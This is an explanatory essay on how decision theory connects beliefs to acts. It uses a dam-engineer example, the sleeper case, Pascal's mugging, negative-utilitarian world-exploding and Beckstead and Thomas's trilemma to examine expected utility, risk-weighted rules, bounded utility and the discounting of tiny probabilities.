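# When a belief seems to demand drastic action: how decision theory gets from beliefs to acts, and where norms and caution fit

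## The claim, the objection to it, and the parts of a decision

Decision theory is the study of how people reason, or should reason, when making a choice. Under its standard account, expected utility theory, someone who is unsure what will happen should prefer the option with the best average result, weighting each possible result by its probability. The theory applies to choosing between the bus and a taxi, and also to a powerful person deciding whether to pursue sweeping social change (both examples are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, 2015).

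A hard case for it is a person whose belief seems to require drastic action. Suppose an engineer believes that a dam will fail tonight. She could break into the control room and open the gates, which would flood several farms and might save a town. The reasons against breaking in include the law, the chance that she has misread her instruments, and the fact that people don't usually do this. One view is that each of these is another belief to include in her calculation. The rival view is that norms and caution bear on her choice in some other way.

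### An exchange in 2020

In a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, Mati Roy observed that some beliefs naively seem to imply radical and dangerous actions, though there are often rational reasons not to act on them. Roy thought most people do not need these reasons because they do not take ideas very seriously. They do roughly what others do, so mistakes in their explicit reasoning seldom affect their actions. Roy worried about clever people who learn to take ideas seriously and lose the instinct to conform. For them, Roy listed some substitutes for that instinct, such as allowing for the chance that one's whole model is wrong. Roy added that these show when to want more evidence but do not defeat every argument.

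A commenter accepted that some sets of beliefs imply actions under most decision theories, but objected that "radical" and "dangerous" are part of the belief set, not labels added to the action from outside. Thinking the break-in is dangerous means thinking it is likely to hurt people, and the engineer already believes that. The commenter suggested that the reasons for holding back are also beliefs, and asked for one example of a rational reason, for acting or for refraining, that is not a belief.

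Roy did not produce one, but replied that people without certain "general / meta beliefs" decide worse, often in ways they sense intuitively but miss when reasoning explicitly. Roy's two cases were whether falling asleep amounts to dying, and Pascal's mugging, where a stranger extracts money by promising a vast reward that is almost certainly not coming. The commenter took this to mean that false beliefs are the danger, in which case the defence is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising one's confidence in a claim given new evidence.

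By calling the defences beliefs, Roy had conceded a good deal. How much depends on what else, besides beliefs, goes into a decision.

### Options, outcomes, credences, utilities and a rule

The options are the acts open to the person choosing. An outcome is one way things could turn out after an act, described finely enough to include whatever matters to her about it. Her credence in a claim is how confident she is that it is true, as a number from 0 to 1. A utility is a number for how strongly an outcome counts for or against the act that leads to it. With all of these in place, a decision rule picks the act. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility, which for an act A with possible outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on is

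EU(A) = P(O₁ | A) × u(O₁) + P(O₂ | A) × u(O₂) + …

Here u(O₁) is the utility of the first outcome and P(O₁ | A) is her credence in that outcome given that she does A. The credence is conditional on the act because the act can affect how likely the outcome is. For example, a smoker deciding whether to quit cares how long she will live, and her credence in a long life should differ between the two options. This version of the formula goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. It fits the commenter's description of a belief set as partly consisting of everything one predicts conditional on an act.

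In *Bayesian Mindset*, Karnofsky considers paying $10 for travel insurance that would refund a $500 fare, and he has about a 1% chance of using it. The expected refund is 1% of $500, or $5, so he should not buy it. (Treating dollars as utilities introduces little error when the sums are this small.) If his credence rises to 3%, the expected refund is $15 and he should buy. Buying can also make sense at 1% if the loss matters more. A traveller who would be stranded without the fare might mind losing it as much as a richer one minds losing $1,500, and 1% of $1,500 is again $15. Someone who saw only the purchase could not tell whether the buyer thought the loss more likely or minded it more.

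The numbers are partly invented, but there are rough ways to estimate them. For credences, Karnofsky imagines a ticket that pays $100 if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who would refuse to buy the ticket at $80 and refuse to sell it at $20 has a credence between 0.2 and 0.8.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure utilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok's utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1, or 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful.

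### Why an act needs a desire as well as a belief

The two kinds of number reflect an older picture of action, in which an act requires both a belief about how things are and a desire that fixes what matters. Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in their "direction of fit". PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* explains that a belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is supposed to get the world to match it.

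Hume gave the classic statement in the eighteenth century, arguing in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that reason alone can never move anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and the arithmetic would not move him to act if he wanted nothing. Hume also concluded, in a less often quoted step, that if reason cannot start an action, it cannot stop one either, because "nothing can oppose or retard the impulse of passion, but a contrary impulse". A passion is open to rational criticism only when it rests on a false belief about what exists, or when the person has chosen means that will not achieve the end. If a person makes neither mistake, Hume thought, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

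This supports both sides of the 2020 exchange, though not equally. Whenever an act is contrary to reason, the fault is in some belief, as the commenter suspected. But the engineer's reluctance to drown farmers is not a belief. It is a contrary impulse in Hume's sense, and it is half of a good reason to stay at home.

Davidson, in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), which reprints his 1963 paper, gave the picture its modern form. A person's primary reason for an act consists of a "pro attitude" towards acts of some kind and a belief that this act is of that kind. Pro attitudes include wants and urges, and also moral views and social conventions, so far as these are attitudes of the person acting. Davidson also noticed that people rarely mention both parts. A sailor who explains that he is easing the jib because it will stop the mainsail from backing doesn't need to add that he wants to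 stop it. This habit largely explains why a belief alone can seem to imply an act. "The dam is going to fail" sounds like a reason to open the gates because nearly everyone wants the town to survive, but a saboteur with the same credence who wanted the town destroyed would have no such reason to open them.

Michael Huemer disputes this picture in *Moral Motivation*. He points to people who want to do something, judge that it would be unjust, and refrain because of that judgment. Some might reply that they must have desired to be just, but Huemer answers that if "desire" covers every motive, it is trivial that all action stems from desire. The same complaint applies to the commenter's challenge. If "belief" covers anything that could count as a reason, there can be no reason that is not a belief, and the failure to find one proves nothing.

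### What the axioms establish

The best-known argument for maximising expected utility starts from preferences and works backwards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern laid down four conditions:

- Completeness: the person can rank any two options.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
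- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does after someone mixes the same chance of the same third thing into both.

They proved that anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, for some assignment of utilities. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the result to cases where the chooser isn't given probabilities, so that her preferences determine her credences too. There is some reason to accept the conditions. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay to trade A for B, B for C and C for A, ending up with what she had at the start but less money.

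But the theorems concern only consistency. Hume's man who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger can satisfy every axiom, and so can an engineer who is certain, on no evidence, that the dam is about to fail. The theorems don't determine which utilities to have, and they barely constrain which credences to start from. Bayes' rule doesn't fill this gap, contrary to what the commenter hoped. It determines how a credence should change when evidence arrives, but doesn't help with a consideration that never occurred to the person.

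Philosophers also dispute whether the theorems support the rule. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* treats them as the most compelling argument for it, but Meacham and Weisberg (2011) deny that they can justify it. Part of the difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* also records, is that the credences and utilities a theorist infers from someone's preferences may not be her actual beliefs and desires. This matters particularly for Roy's readers, who begin with a belief and want to know what to prefer, because the theorems begin with a full set of preferences.

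Wei Dai argues in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* that preferences that fit one probability function and one utility function also fit a pair of probability functions, and that one can mix the pair until it is no longer clear which of the two represents the beliefs. If that is right, it is somewhat arbitrary to insist that a given reason is "really" a belief. "Input to the calculation" would be a safer phrase, and it is probably closest to what the commenter meant, since the commenter's belief sets included "deontological beliefs", or beliefs about duties and prohibitions.

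### Three questions in one

Roy and the commenter were arguing about three things at once. One was whether a belief on its own implies an act. On Hume's and Davidson's view, it does not, and the saboteur example shows why. Huemer's objection leaves this view mostly intact, because the beliefs he thinks can move people are judgments that something is unjust or unwise, and a purely factual belief about a dam is not such a judgment. So a striking belief implies an act only when combined with utilities, other credences and a decision rule.

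The calculation can recommend something dangerous even when nothing is missing from it, and this is the strongest form of the commenter's objection. People accept a very small chance of death when they cross the road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, and larger stakes justify larger risks. Suppose the engineer's credence in a collapse is 0.5, a collapse would kill 1,000 people, and opening the gates would prevent those deaths but kill 4. If she counts only lives, she is comparing 500 expected deaths with 4. She would be wrong to mark the break-in down again for being dangerous, because the danger is those 4 deaths and she has already counted them.

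Roy's claim is strongest when applied to where the 0.5 came from and what the engineer left out because it did not come to mind. *Decision Theory*, an article at Encyclopedia.com, presents expected utility as a way to assess the results of decision procedures, not as the procedure to follow. This distinction eases much of the disagreement. The commenter can be right about the standard, that whatever ought to change the choice ought to show up in a complete assessment, while Roy is right about the procedure, since a fallible person who has left out many relevant considerations may do better to distrust the total she calculates.

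This leaves open whether norms and caution are the same kind of input as the rest. The engineer's respect for the law could be a credence that break-ins by worried engineers end badly. It could also be a utility, if she minds breaking the law for its own sake, or it could remove the break-in from her options.

Caution could even be part of the decision rule. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The economist Maurice Allais devised the original version of this pair of choices, and no assignment of utilities to the sums of money makes both choices maximise expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak accounts for them by adding a risk function, separate from credences and utilities, which measures how willing someone is to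 trade chances of something good for risks of something bad. A defender of the standard rule can reply that winning nothing feels worse after turning down a sure thing, and count that regret as part of the outcome, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. That makes caution an ordinary input to the rule again, but the same move would reconcile the rule with almost any choice.

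## Writing out the belief set and computing what it recommends

The commenter's "belief set" is something a person can put on paper, along with her utilities, before she argues with anyone about decision rules. The work goes in this order:

1. List the options, including doing nothing, waiting, and acts milder than the drastic one.
2. List the outcomes that each option could have, with a credence in each outcome given that option.
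3. Give every outcome a utility.
4. Apply the decision rule.
5. Change one number at a time until the recommendation flips, and consider whether the true number might lie on the far side of that point.

The last step matters because most of the numbers are guesses. *On expected utility, part 2*, an essay on when to accept a likely failure, gives the example of someone who wants to go for a walk but has heard at the pub that deer are passing through. If they come, they will eat her garden unless she stays in to shoo them off. The garden is worth ten walks to her. Suppose the best outcome (a walk and a garden) scores 1 and the worst (a walk and no garden) scores 0. Staying in then scores 0.9 whether or not the deer come, because she keeps the garden but misses a walk worth a tenth as much. If p is her credence that the deer will come, walking scores 1 − p, and the options tie at p = 0.1.

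She no longer needs to estimate the chance, only to judge whether it is above or below one in ten. She may object that nobody can estimate the movements of deer, but if she wants to maximise expected utility, either going or staying commits her to a judgement.

### The person who will not go to sleep

Roy's example of the sleeper has the same structure but much higher stakes. The sleeper thinks that a break in consciousness is death, so that whoever wakes up tomorrow will have her memories but will be someone else. It seems to follow that she should stay awake as long as she can.

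Suppose her credence in this view is 0.9, and that she could live for about 10 days without sleep. If she sleeps tonight, she gets 1 more day if the view is true and 40 years, or 14,600 days, if it is false. Counting each day of her life as one unit of utility:

EU(stay awake) = 10

EU(sleep) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 14,600 ≈ 1,461

Sleeping is better by a factor of about 146, even though she is 90% confident that it will kill her. To find the flip, let q be her credence in the ordinary view, on which people survive sleep. Sleeping is better whenever

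q × 14,600 + (1 − q) × 1 > 10

which means whenever q is above 9/14,599, or about 0.0006. She would have to be more than 99.9% sure of her theory before staying awake made sense. The drastic recommendation came from treating 0.9 as if it were 1, which deletes the 14,600 days from the sum.

These assumptions are crude. The 10 days are stipulated, and the tenth day without sleep surely isn't worth as much as an ordinary one. The sum also gives no weight to her family or to the person who would wake up in her place. Correcting these assumptions would mostly favour sleep. Even if she were certain of her theory, she should go to bed if she cared about her successor's days a thousandth as much as her own, since sleeping would then score 1 + 14.6. Roy described the doubt as one about whether to care about such breaks at all. That makes it moral uncertainty, but the sum is the same if a day of life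 counts equally on both views.

The two-option version also leaves out the easy option of staying up for one extra night and sleeping tomorrow. If her theory is true, that gives her 2 days instead of 1. At a credence of 0.9, the expected gain is 0.9 of a day, so she should stay up unless the lost sleep would be as bad for her as losing nine ordinary days if the theory is false. Her belief does therefore affect what she should do, but it doesn't justify anything fatal.

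### What "so I must" leaves out

The sleeper's mistake was in her credence, but often the credence is defensible and the mistake is in the reasoning from belief to action. People who argue "I believe X, so I must do Y" usually leave out four premises: that Y would work, that nothing milder would, that the side effects are small, and that the values behind the choice are right.

The engineer at the dam relied on all four when she compared 500 expected deaths with 4. With the hidden numbers written in, opening the gates beats doing nothing when

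p × w × L > k × D

Here p is her credence in a collapse, w is the chance that opening the gates would save the town if the dam is going to fail, L is the number of lives at stake, D is the number of people the released water would kill, and k is how much a death she causes counts relative to one she fails to prevent. In her original calculation, she used 0.5 for p, 1,000 for L and 4 for D, and assumed that w and k were both 1. The table shows what happens when she changes one premise and keeps the others the same. The figures are expected deaths, except that the last row weights the deaths she causes by k.

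| Premise | New assumption | Open the gates now | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 4 | 500 (do nothing) |
| Opening the gates would work | The reservoir drains too slowly to help | 504 | 500 (do nothing) |
| Nothing milder would work | She can ring the dam's operators first. There is a 60% chance that they release the water safely, and she opens the gates if they don't | 4 | 1.6 (ring first) |
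| The side effects are small | The water would kill 600 people | 600 | 500 (do nothing) |
| The values are right | One death she causes counts as much as 200 she fails to prevent | 800 | 500 (do nothing) |

Most of these changes are large. If only one value changed, reversing the recommendation would require w below 0.008, D above 500, or k above 125. Even if her credence in the collapse dropped from 0.5 to 0.005, she should still open the gates. An engineer who tested her premises one by one would reasonably conclude that none of them was fragile.

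But the effects of changing these numbers multiply. Suppose her credence is really 0.05, the gates have a 50% chance of helping, the water would kill 20 people, and a death she causes counts double. None of these changes would reverse the result alone. Together they give 25 on the left of the inequality and 40 on the right, so she should stay at home.

The phone call is the only change in the table that doesn't require her to have been badly wrong about something. Calling is better because she can try it first and still break in if it fails, but this depends on how long she has. If the 0.5 probability is spread evenly over a ten-hour night, each minute of delay adds about 0.8 expected deaths. The call prevents 2.4, so it is worth making only if it takes less than three minutes. "There is no time for anything else" is a factual premise like the others, and someone who relies on it should be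 able to say roughly how much time there is.

### When the values do the work

Sometimes nearly everybody accepts the factual premises, and the recommended act is still monstrous. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) challenged Karl Popper's proposal that ethics should demand the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Smart argued that using it is bound to reduce suffering, because people now alive are certain to suffer somewhat before they die naturally. Under Popper's proposal, he concluded, the ruler has a duty to use the weapon and become a "benevolent world-exploder".

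Someone with ordinary beliefs about the world can reach this result. Suppose the ruler and an adviser agree that the future holds 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. The adviser subtracts suffering from happiness, and scores survival at 90 and extinction at 0. The ruler counts only suffering, and scores survival at −10 and extinction at 0. They share every credence but recommend opposite acts because they weigh suffering against happiness differently. Anyone who thinks that a unit of suffering outweighs more than ten units of happiness will side with the ruler.

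Popper had two further principles, roughly that one should tolerate the tolerant and that there should be no tyranny, and exploding the world seems to violate at least one of them. Smart replied that even a well-meaning tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, which could not happen after the explosion. If Popper kept the two principles as independent rules, they would conflict with the demand to reduce suffering, and Smart thought that anyone who took that demand seriously would override them. His point about the long run should worry anyone who treats norms purely as predictions about consequences, because a norm that matters only for its usual effects gives no reason against an act drastic enough to prevent those effects.

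Negative utilitarians have several replies. Knutsson (2017) argues that killing everyone might well not reduce suffering in practice. If only humans died, there would be room for more wild animals, many of them with bad lives, and no people left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again. He also sees strong tactical reasons to compromise with people who have other values. The Center for Reducing Suffering makes a similar case for cooperation, partly because many value systems already agree on preventing the worst outcomes. Knutsson admits that some considerations point the other way, for instance that extinction would stop humans from spreading suffering beyond Earth, and he does not try to decide which side is stronger.

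These replies add premises that the ruler left out, and they weaken Smart's example as he wrote it. If animals multiply once humans are gone, the weapon is not "bound to" diminish suffering. But a critic can repair the example by stipulating a weapon that permanently ends all sentient life, which leaves only the values in dispute.

For that version, Knutsson instead answers that ordinary utilitarianism has the same problem. If someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total well-being was slightly greater, ordinary utilitarianism implies that she should. He finds this worse than the negative utilitarian's conclusion, because killing to prevent something bad, as when a vet puts down an injured animal, is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, unlike killing to make room for happier beings. He also rejects, for both theories, the defence that a good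 utilitarian would train herself never to kill in this way. The killing would still be right under her theory, which would probably also require her to calculate when the stakes are this high.

Knutsson claims only that the world-exploder is no reason to prefer ordinary utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism, and he may well be right. Someone committed to neither theory could reasonably take the pair of examples as evidence against both theories.

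### Whether "dangerous" is more than a label

Karnofsky recommends translating an opinion into the observations one expects if it is true, which offers a way to test the commenter's point about the word "dangerous". For example, "This bill is bad for America" might become a prediction of a debt crisis, a recession or inflation above 3% within two years. "Breaking in is dangerous" becomes the prediction that about 4 people will drown. "Radical" is harder to translate. It could mean that the act is hard to undo, that so few people have tried it that its effects are hard to predict, or that other people will retaliate. Each of these changes an outcome or a credence. Once those changes are made, the word adds nothing, so the commenter seems to be right about most of what people mean by danger.

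The spread of the outcomes is harder to account for than their average. Expected utility theory gives the same score to a guaranteed utility of 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100. Its defenders usually explain caution through the utilities. An even chance of $0 or $100 is worth less to most people than a guaranteed $50, because the second $50 matters less to them than the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes two coffee drinkers for whom this explanation seems too coarse. One cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys every cup as much as the last, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very large upside. Both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two, so under the standard theory the second cup must be worth less than the first to both of them.

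The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if someone maximises expected utility and would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich or poor she is, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. Many people would refuse the small bet, but very few would refuse the large one however much they could win, so their caution probably doesn't come only from the shape of their utility functions.

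Allais responded by adding a term to expected utility for how spread out and lopsided the possible results are, so that riskiness counts against an act over and above its outcomes. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, instead changes the weights on outcomes. In her example, a man can take a dull, stable job with a utility of 4, or join a start-up with a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, so the standard rule narrowly favours it.

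Buchak redescribes the start-up as a guaranteed 1 with possible gains on top: an 80% chance of 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2, and a 1% chance of a further 1. The total is still 4.01. A risk function r then adjusts each of these chances. If r(p) = p², the 80% counts as 64% and the 30% counts as 9%:

1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 ≈ 3.10

The stable job now ranks well above the start-up. The man gives less weight to benefits he would get only if things went well, but he is no more pessimistic about the start-up and values success as much as before. This weighting may be what the commenter asked for, a reason to refrain that isn't a belief.

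When the outcomes are lives saved, there is a good argument against weighting for spread. *On expected utility, part 2* compares saving one person for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Imagine an urn of 100 numbered balls, where drawing ball 1 saves all 1,000. Moving one man's rescue from ball 1 to ball 2 doesn't make the lottery better or worse, because the balls are equally likely. After enough such moves, every ball saves ten people, so the gamble is as good as saving ten for certain. Someone who uses Buchak's rule has to reject the first move and say that it matters which ball saves the man, even though his chance of rescue is the same. That seems to me a real problem when other people's lives are at stake, and much less of one for a man choosing a job.

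Ruin raises a related worry. Suppose a bet triples the stake half the time and loses it the other half. A gambler who values every dollar equally should stake all she has every time she is offered the bet. After ten rounds, her average result is about 58 times what she started with, but her chance of having anything left is 1 in 1,024. Describing the outcomes more fully often helps, because "loses her savings" should include everything she can no longer do. But it doesn't help a gambler who values the ten-millionth dollar as much as the first. She needs different utilities, perhaps with an upper limit, or a different rule. A rule that refuses any chance of ruin, however small, is unworkable because it would rule out crossing the road. It also breaks the continuity axiom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

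A risk-averse rule also does not always recommend the act that looks cautious. For the engineer, doing nothing is the gamble, because either nobody dies or 1,000 people do. With r(p) = p², doing nothing scores −750 instead of −500, while opening the gates stays at −4, so risk aversion gives her a stronger reason to break in.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, found the same effect when humanity's whole future is at stake. He compared doing nothing with giving to one of two imaginary charities, the first working for a long and happy human future and the second for a painless end to humanity. On his numbers, which he admits are speculative, giving to the first charity raises the probability of a long happy future, but it also raises the probability of a long miserable one by a third as much. Expected utility theory recommends the first charity. Buchak's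 rule recommends the second to anyone risk-averse enough to prefer 35 certain sightings of new bird species to an even chance of 100 or none. At about that level of risk aversion, the rule weights the one-in-a-million chance of the best future as if it were one in a billion, and raises the weight on the worst future by half.

Pettigrew expected many readers to treat this as a refutation of the premises. In the abstract of a later version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he stays agnostic about what to conclude. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply in *The Monist*, argues that the conclusion wouldn't follow even if so much risk aversion were justified, because it might be better to work directly on reducing the dangers that future people will face. This milder act was not one of the three options in Pettigrew's calculation.

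## Checking whether a tiny probability drives the result

Sometimes one very unlikely outcome determines the result of the calculation. To check for this, a person can delete every outcome whose probability is below some small threshold, say one in a million, and apply the decision rule again. The engineer at the dam would get the same answer, because her credence in a collapse is 0.5. If the answer changes, the choice of decision rule matters a great deal, and decision theorists disagree about which rule is right.

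### Pascal's mugging

Roy's second example, Pascal's mugging, is the best-known case. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named it in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet anyway and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Losing the wallet would cost him the equivalent of one happy day. The mugger therefore promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days (10¹⁸), which makes the expected gain

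10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days

Pascal can't find a mistake in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

Pascal could have replied that a bigger promise deserves less belief. It probably does, but his credence would have to shrink at least as fast as the promise grows, without limit. Yudkowsky pointed out that some respectable ways of setting credences don't guarantee this. If simpler hypotheses get more credence, for example, the mugger can make his number far larger by adding a few symbols, which barely complicates his story and so barely lowers its credence. Pascal could also suppose that some other power will reward him for keeping the wallet, but the two chances would have to cancel almost exactly. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, considers the same reply to promises of infinite reward and finds such exact cancelling suspiciously convenient.

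Barrett's own example involves no mugger, so there is no suspicion of fraud. A donor can give to a malaria charity that will certainly save 1,000 happy lives, or she can fund research into a mythical substance that might solve all our problems. The research has a one in a billion billion (10⁻¹⁸) chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives, and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected value is 10⁻¹⁸ × 10²⁷, or a billion lives, which is a million times that of the charity. If the donor maximises expected value, she funds the research and the 1,000 people die, almost certainly with no benefit to anyone.

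The general thesis behind this verdict is fanaticism, the view that for any guaranteed good and any probability above zero, however small, there is some good large enough that a gamble with that probability of getting it is better than the guaranteed good. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be must accept fanaticism.

### How ordinary bets lead there

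Few people would fund the mythical substance, but a series of much more normal-looking bets can also leave everything depending on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX at the time, whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. He also asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried accepted the game as a pure hypothetical, on the assumption that the two Earths would never interact, since otherwise a second one might not double the value. When Cowen suggested that he would end up gambling everyone out of existence, Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead reach an enormously valuable existence.

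Each round multiplies expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. After ten rounds, expected value is up by about 22% (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22), but the chance that anything is left is only about 0.12% (0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.0012). All of the expected value comes from that unlikely outcome, in which there are 1,024 Earths. After 21 rounds, the chance that anything is left is below one in a million.

No single round contains a probability below 49%, so a player has to test the whole series of bets to find the tiny probability. Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, quoted the exchange alongside the sentencing judge's remark that Bankman-Fried was willing to flip a coin for the survival of life on Earth. The judge added that the customers' funds were not Bankman-Fried's to use, a separate objection that would apply even to a bet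 with excellent odds.

### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

A player can stop this game by becoming more cautious about losing everything. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a series of trades that is much harder to leave. God gives a dying woman a ticket that is good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years at a slightly lower probability, and so on. After 50,000 trades, her ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and she dies that night.

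Each swap looked good, but the series as a whole looks disastrous. Beckstead and Thomas proved that any theory of how good risky options are must have at least one of three awkward properties. On a *reckless* theory, any sure good is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently large, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. On a *timid* theory, a slight cut in probability is sometimes not worth accepting, however much the prize increases. On a *non-transitive* theory, B can be better than A and C better than B without C being better than A.

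The proof is short. Here it is with the probability falling by 1% at each step:

1. Start with one year of happy life for certain.
2. Suppose the theory isn't timid, and that a big enough increase in the prize can always make up for a 1% cut in its probability. Then some larger prize at a probability of 0.99 is better than the certain year.
3. The same reasoning applies to the new ticket, so a still larger prize at 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, is better again. After n steps the probability is 0.99ⁿ. It falls below a half at step 69 and below one in a million at step 1,375.
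4. If the theory is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. It recommends swapping a certain year for a chance of less than one in a million.
5. The argument works for any sure good and any probability above zero, so the theory is reckless.

Someone who thinks that 1% is too much to give up can use 0.1%, which only raises the number of steps to 13,809.

Giving up transitivity would block step 4, but it brings back the problem of the person who pays to trade in a circle. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set that option aside. For most theorists, the choice is between recklessness and timidity. Anyone who would refuse Barrett's mythical substance has to explain where she would stop trading, and why.

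### Putting a limit on utility

Timidity is easiest to explain if utility has an upper limit. Near the limit, even an astronomically larger prize adds almost nothing, so it can't make up for even a small extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas show that expected value theory is timid about a good exactly when the value of that good has an upper limit, and reckless otherwise.

To see this on Barrett's case, suppose the utility of a world with n happy lives is

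u(n) = 1 − e^(−n/k)

This curve starts at 0 and approaches 1 without reaching it, and k controls how quickly. If k is 100 million, then 1,000 lives have a utility of about 0.00001. The research can score at most its probability of success, 10⁻¹⁸, so the charity scores far higher. The curve still favours a good gamble, because research with a 90% chance of working would score 0.9 and beat the charity. Any k between about 440 and 10²¹ gives the intuitive answer in both cases, so the donor doesn't need to choose k precisely.

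One of Barrett's two objections is that the millionth happy life is surely as valuable as the first. A defender can agree but say that the curve describes her attitude to risk, not the value of lives. Beckstead and Thomas are especially doubtful about a limit on the negative side, because additional years of suffering don't seem less bad than earlier ones.

The other complaint is harder to answer. Suppose the donor is almost certain that she lives in a big world of 10¹⁰ people, but there is a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that she is the only person who exists. She can choose between two options:

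| Option | Big world (almost certain) | Small world (probability 10⁻¹⁸) |
|---|---|---|
| Big if Big | 10¹⁰ lives, plus 10⁶⁰ more | 1 life |
| Small if Small | 10¹⁰ lives | 1 life, plus 1 more |

Big if Big is almost certain to add 10⁶⁰ lives, so it should be an easy choice. But with k at 100 million, a world of 10¹⁰ lives is already so close to the upper limit on utility that the extra lives add only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to expected utility. Small if Small adds 10⁻²⁶, even after the donor multiplies by its probability of 10⁻¹⁸, because a second life makes more difference to an almost empty world. To maximize expected utility, she should therefore choose a tiny chance of a tiny gain over a near-certain and enormous one, which Barrett calls worse than fanatical.

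The defender could raise k to a billion, which reverses the verdict, but the problem returns if the big world contains 10¹² lives. With a curve that flattens more slowly, the problem arises only at a larger population, but every curve with an upper limit has some population at which it arises. How much this matters depends on whether the donor will ever face such a choice. It is a poor result for anyone who adopted the limit to stop tiny probabilities from determining her decisions.

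### Ignoring small probabilities

A more direct approach is to treat very small probabilities as if they were zero. The idea is at least three centuries old, and its advocates have suggested very different cut-offs. The naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000 in 1777, Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768 in 1785, and the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed 1 in 2 quadrillion in 2019. The research's 10⁻¹⁸ chance of success is below all three cut-offs, so someone using any of them would ignore it and give to the charity.

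Ignoring unlikely *outcomes* doesn't quite work, because how likely each outcome is depends on how finely one describes them. In a raffle with a million different prizes, every outcome might fall below the cut-off, even though the ticket holder is certain to win something. Barrett describes a better version called tail discounting. The donor ranks an option's possible results from worst to best. She ignores values so high that she has almost no chance of reaching or exceeding them, and values so low that she has almost no chance of doing that badly or worse. Then she calculates expected value from the rest.

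This rule is timid, so anyone who follows it must refuse one of the devil's trades. It seems arbitrary that a ticket should become worthless when its probability drops from just above the cut-off to just below it. Barrett answers that the boundary between negligible and non-negligible probabilities is vague, like the boundary between a heap of sand and a few grains. Removing a single grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but it doesn't follow that one grain is a heap. This vagueness explains why each trade looks harmless on its own, but not which trade the woman on her deathbed should refuse, although she would clearly do better to stop somewhere than to make all 50,000.

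Tail discounting has a more serious problem, which Barrett credits partly to Pietro Cibinel's 2023 paper *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*. Suppose there is already a 1% chance that 10²⁷ happy lives will exist whatever the donor does, and funding the research raises that chance from 0.01 to 0.01 + 10⁻¹⁸. Since 1% is above any sensible cut-off, the donor can no longer ignore the outcome, and the extra 10⁻¹⁸ is again worth a billion lives. Tail discounting now implies that she should fund the research, although only the background chance has changed and her contribution is as unlikely to matter as before.

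In most real long shots, an act slightly raises a probability that is already moderate. A voter's candidate, for example, already has some chance of winning without her vote, rather than facing certain defeat, and her vote raises that chance slightly. A rule that ignores small probabilities but counts small changes in large ones will rarely help her.

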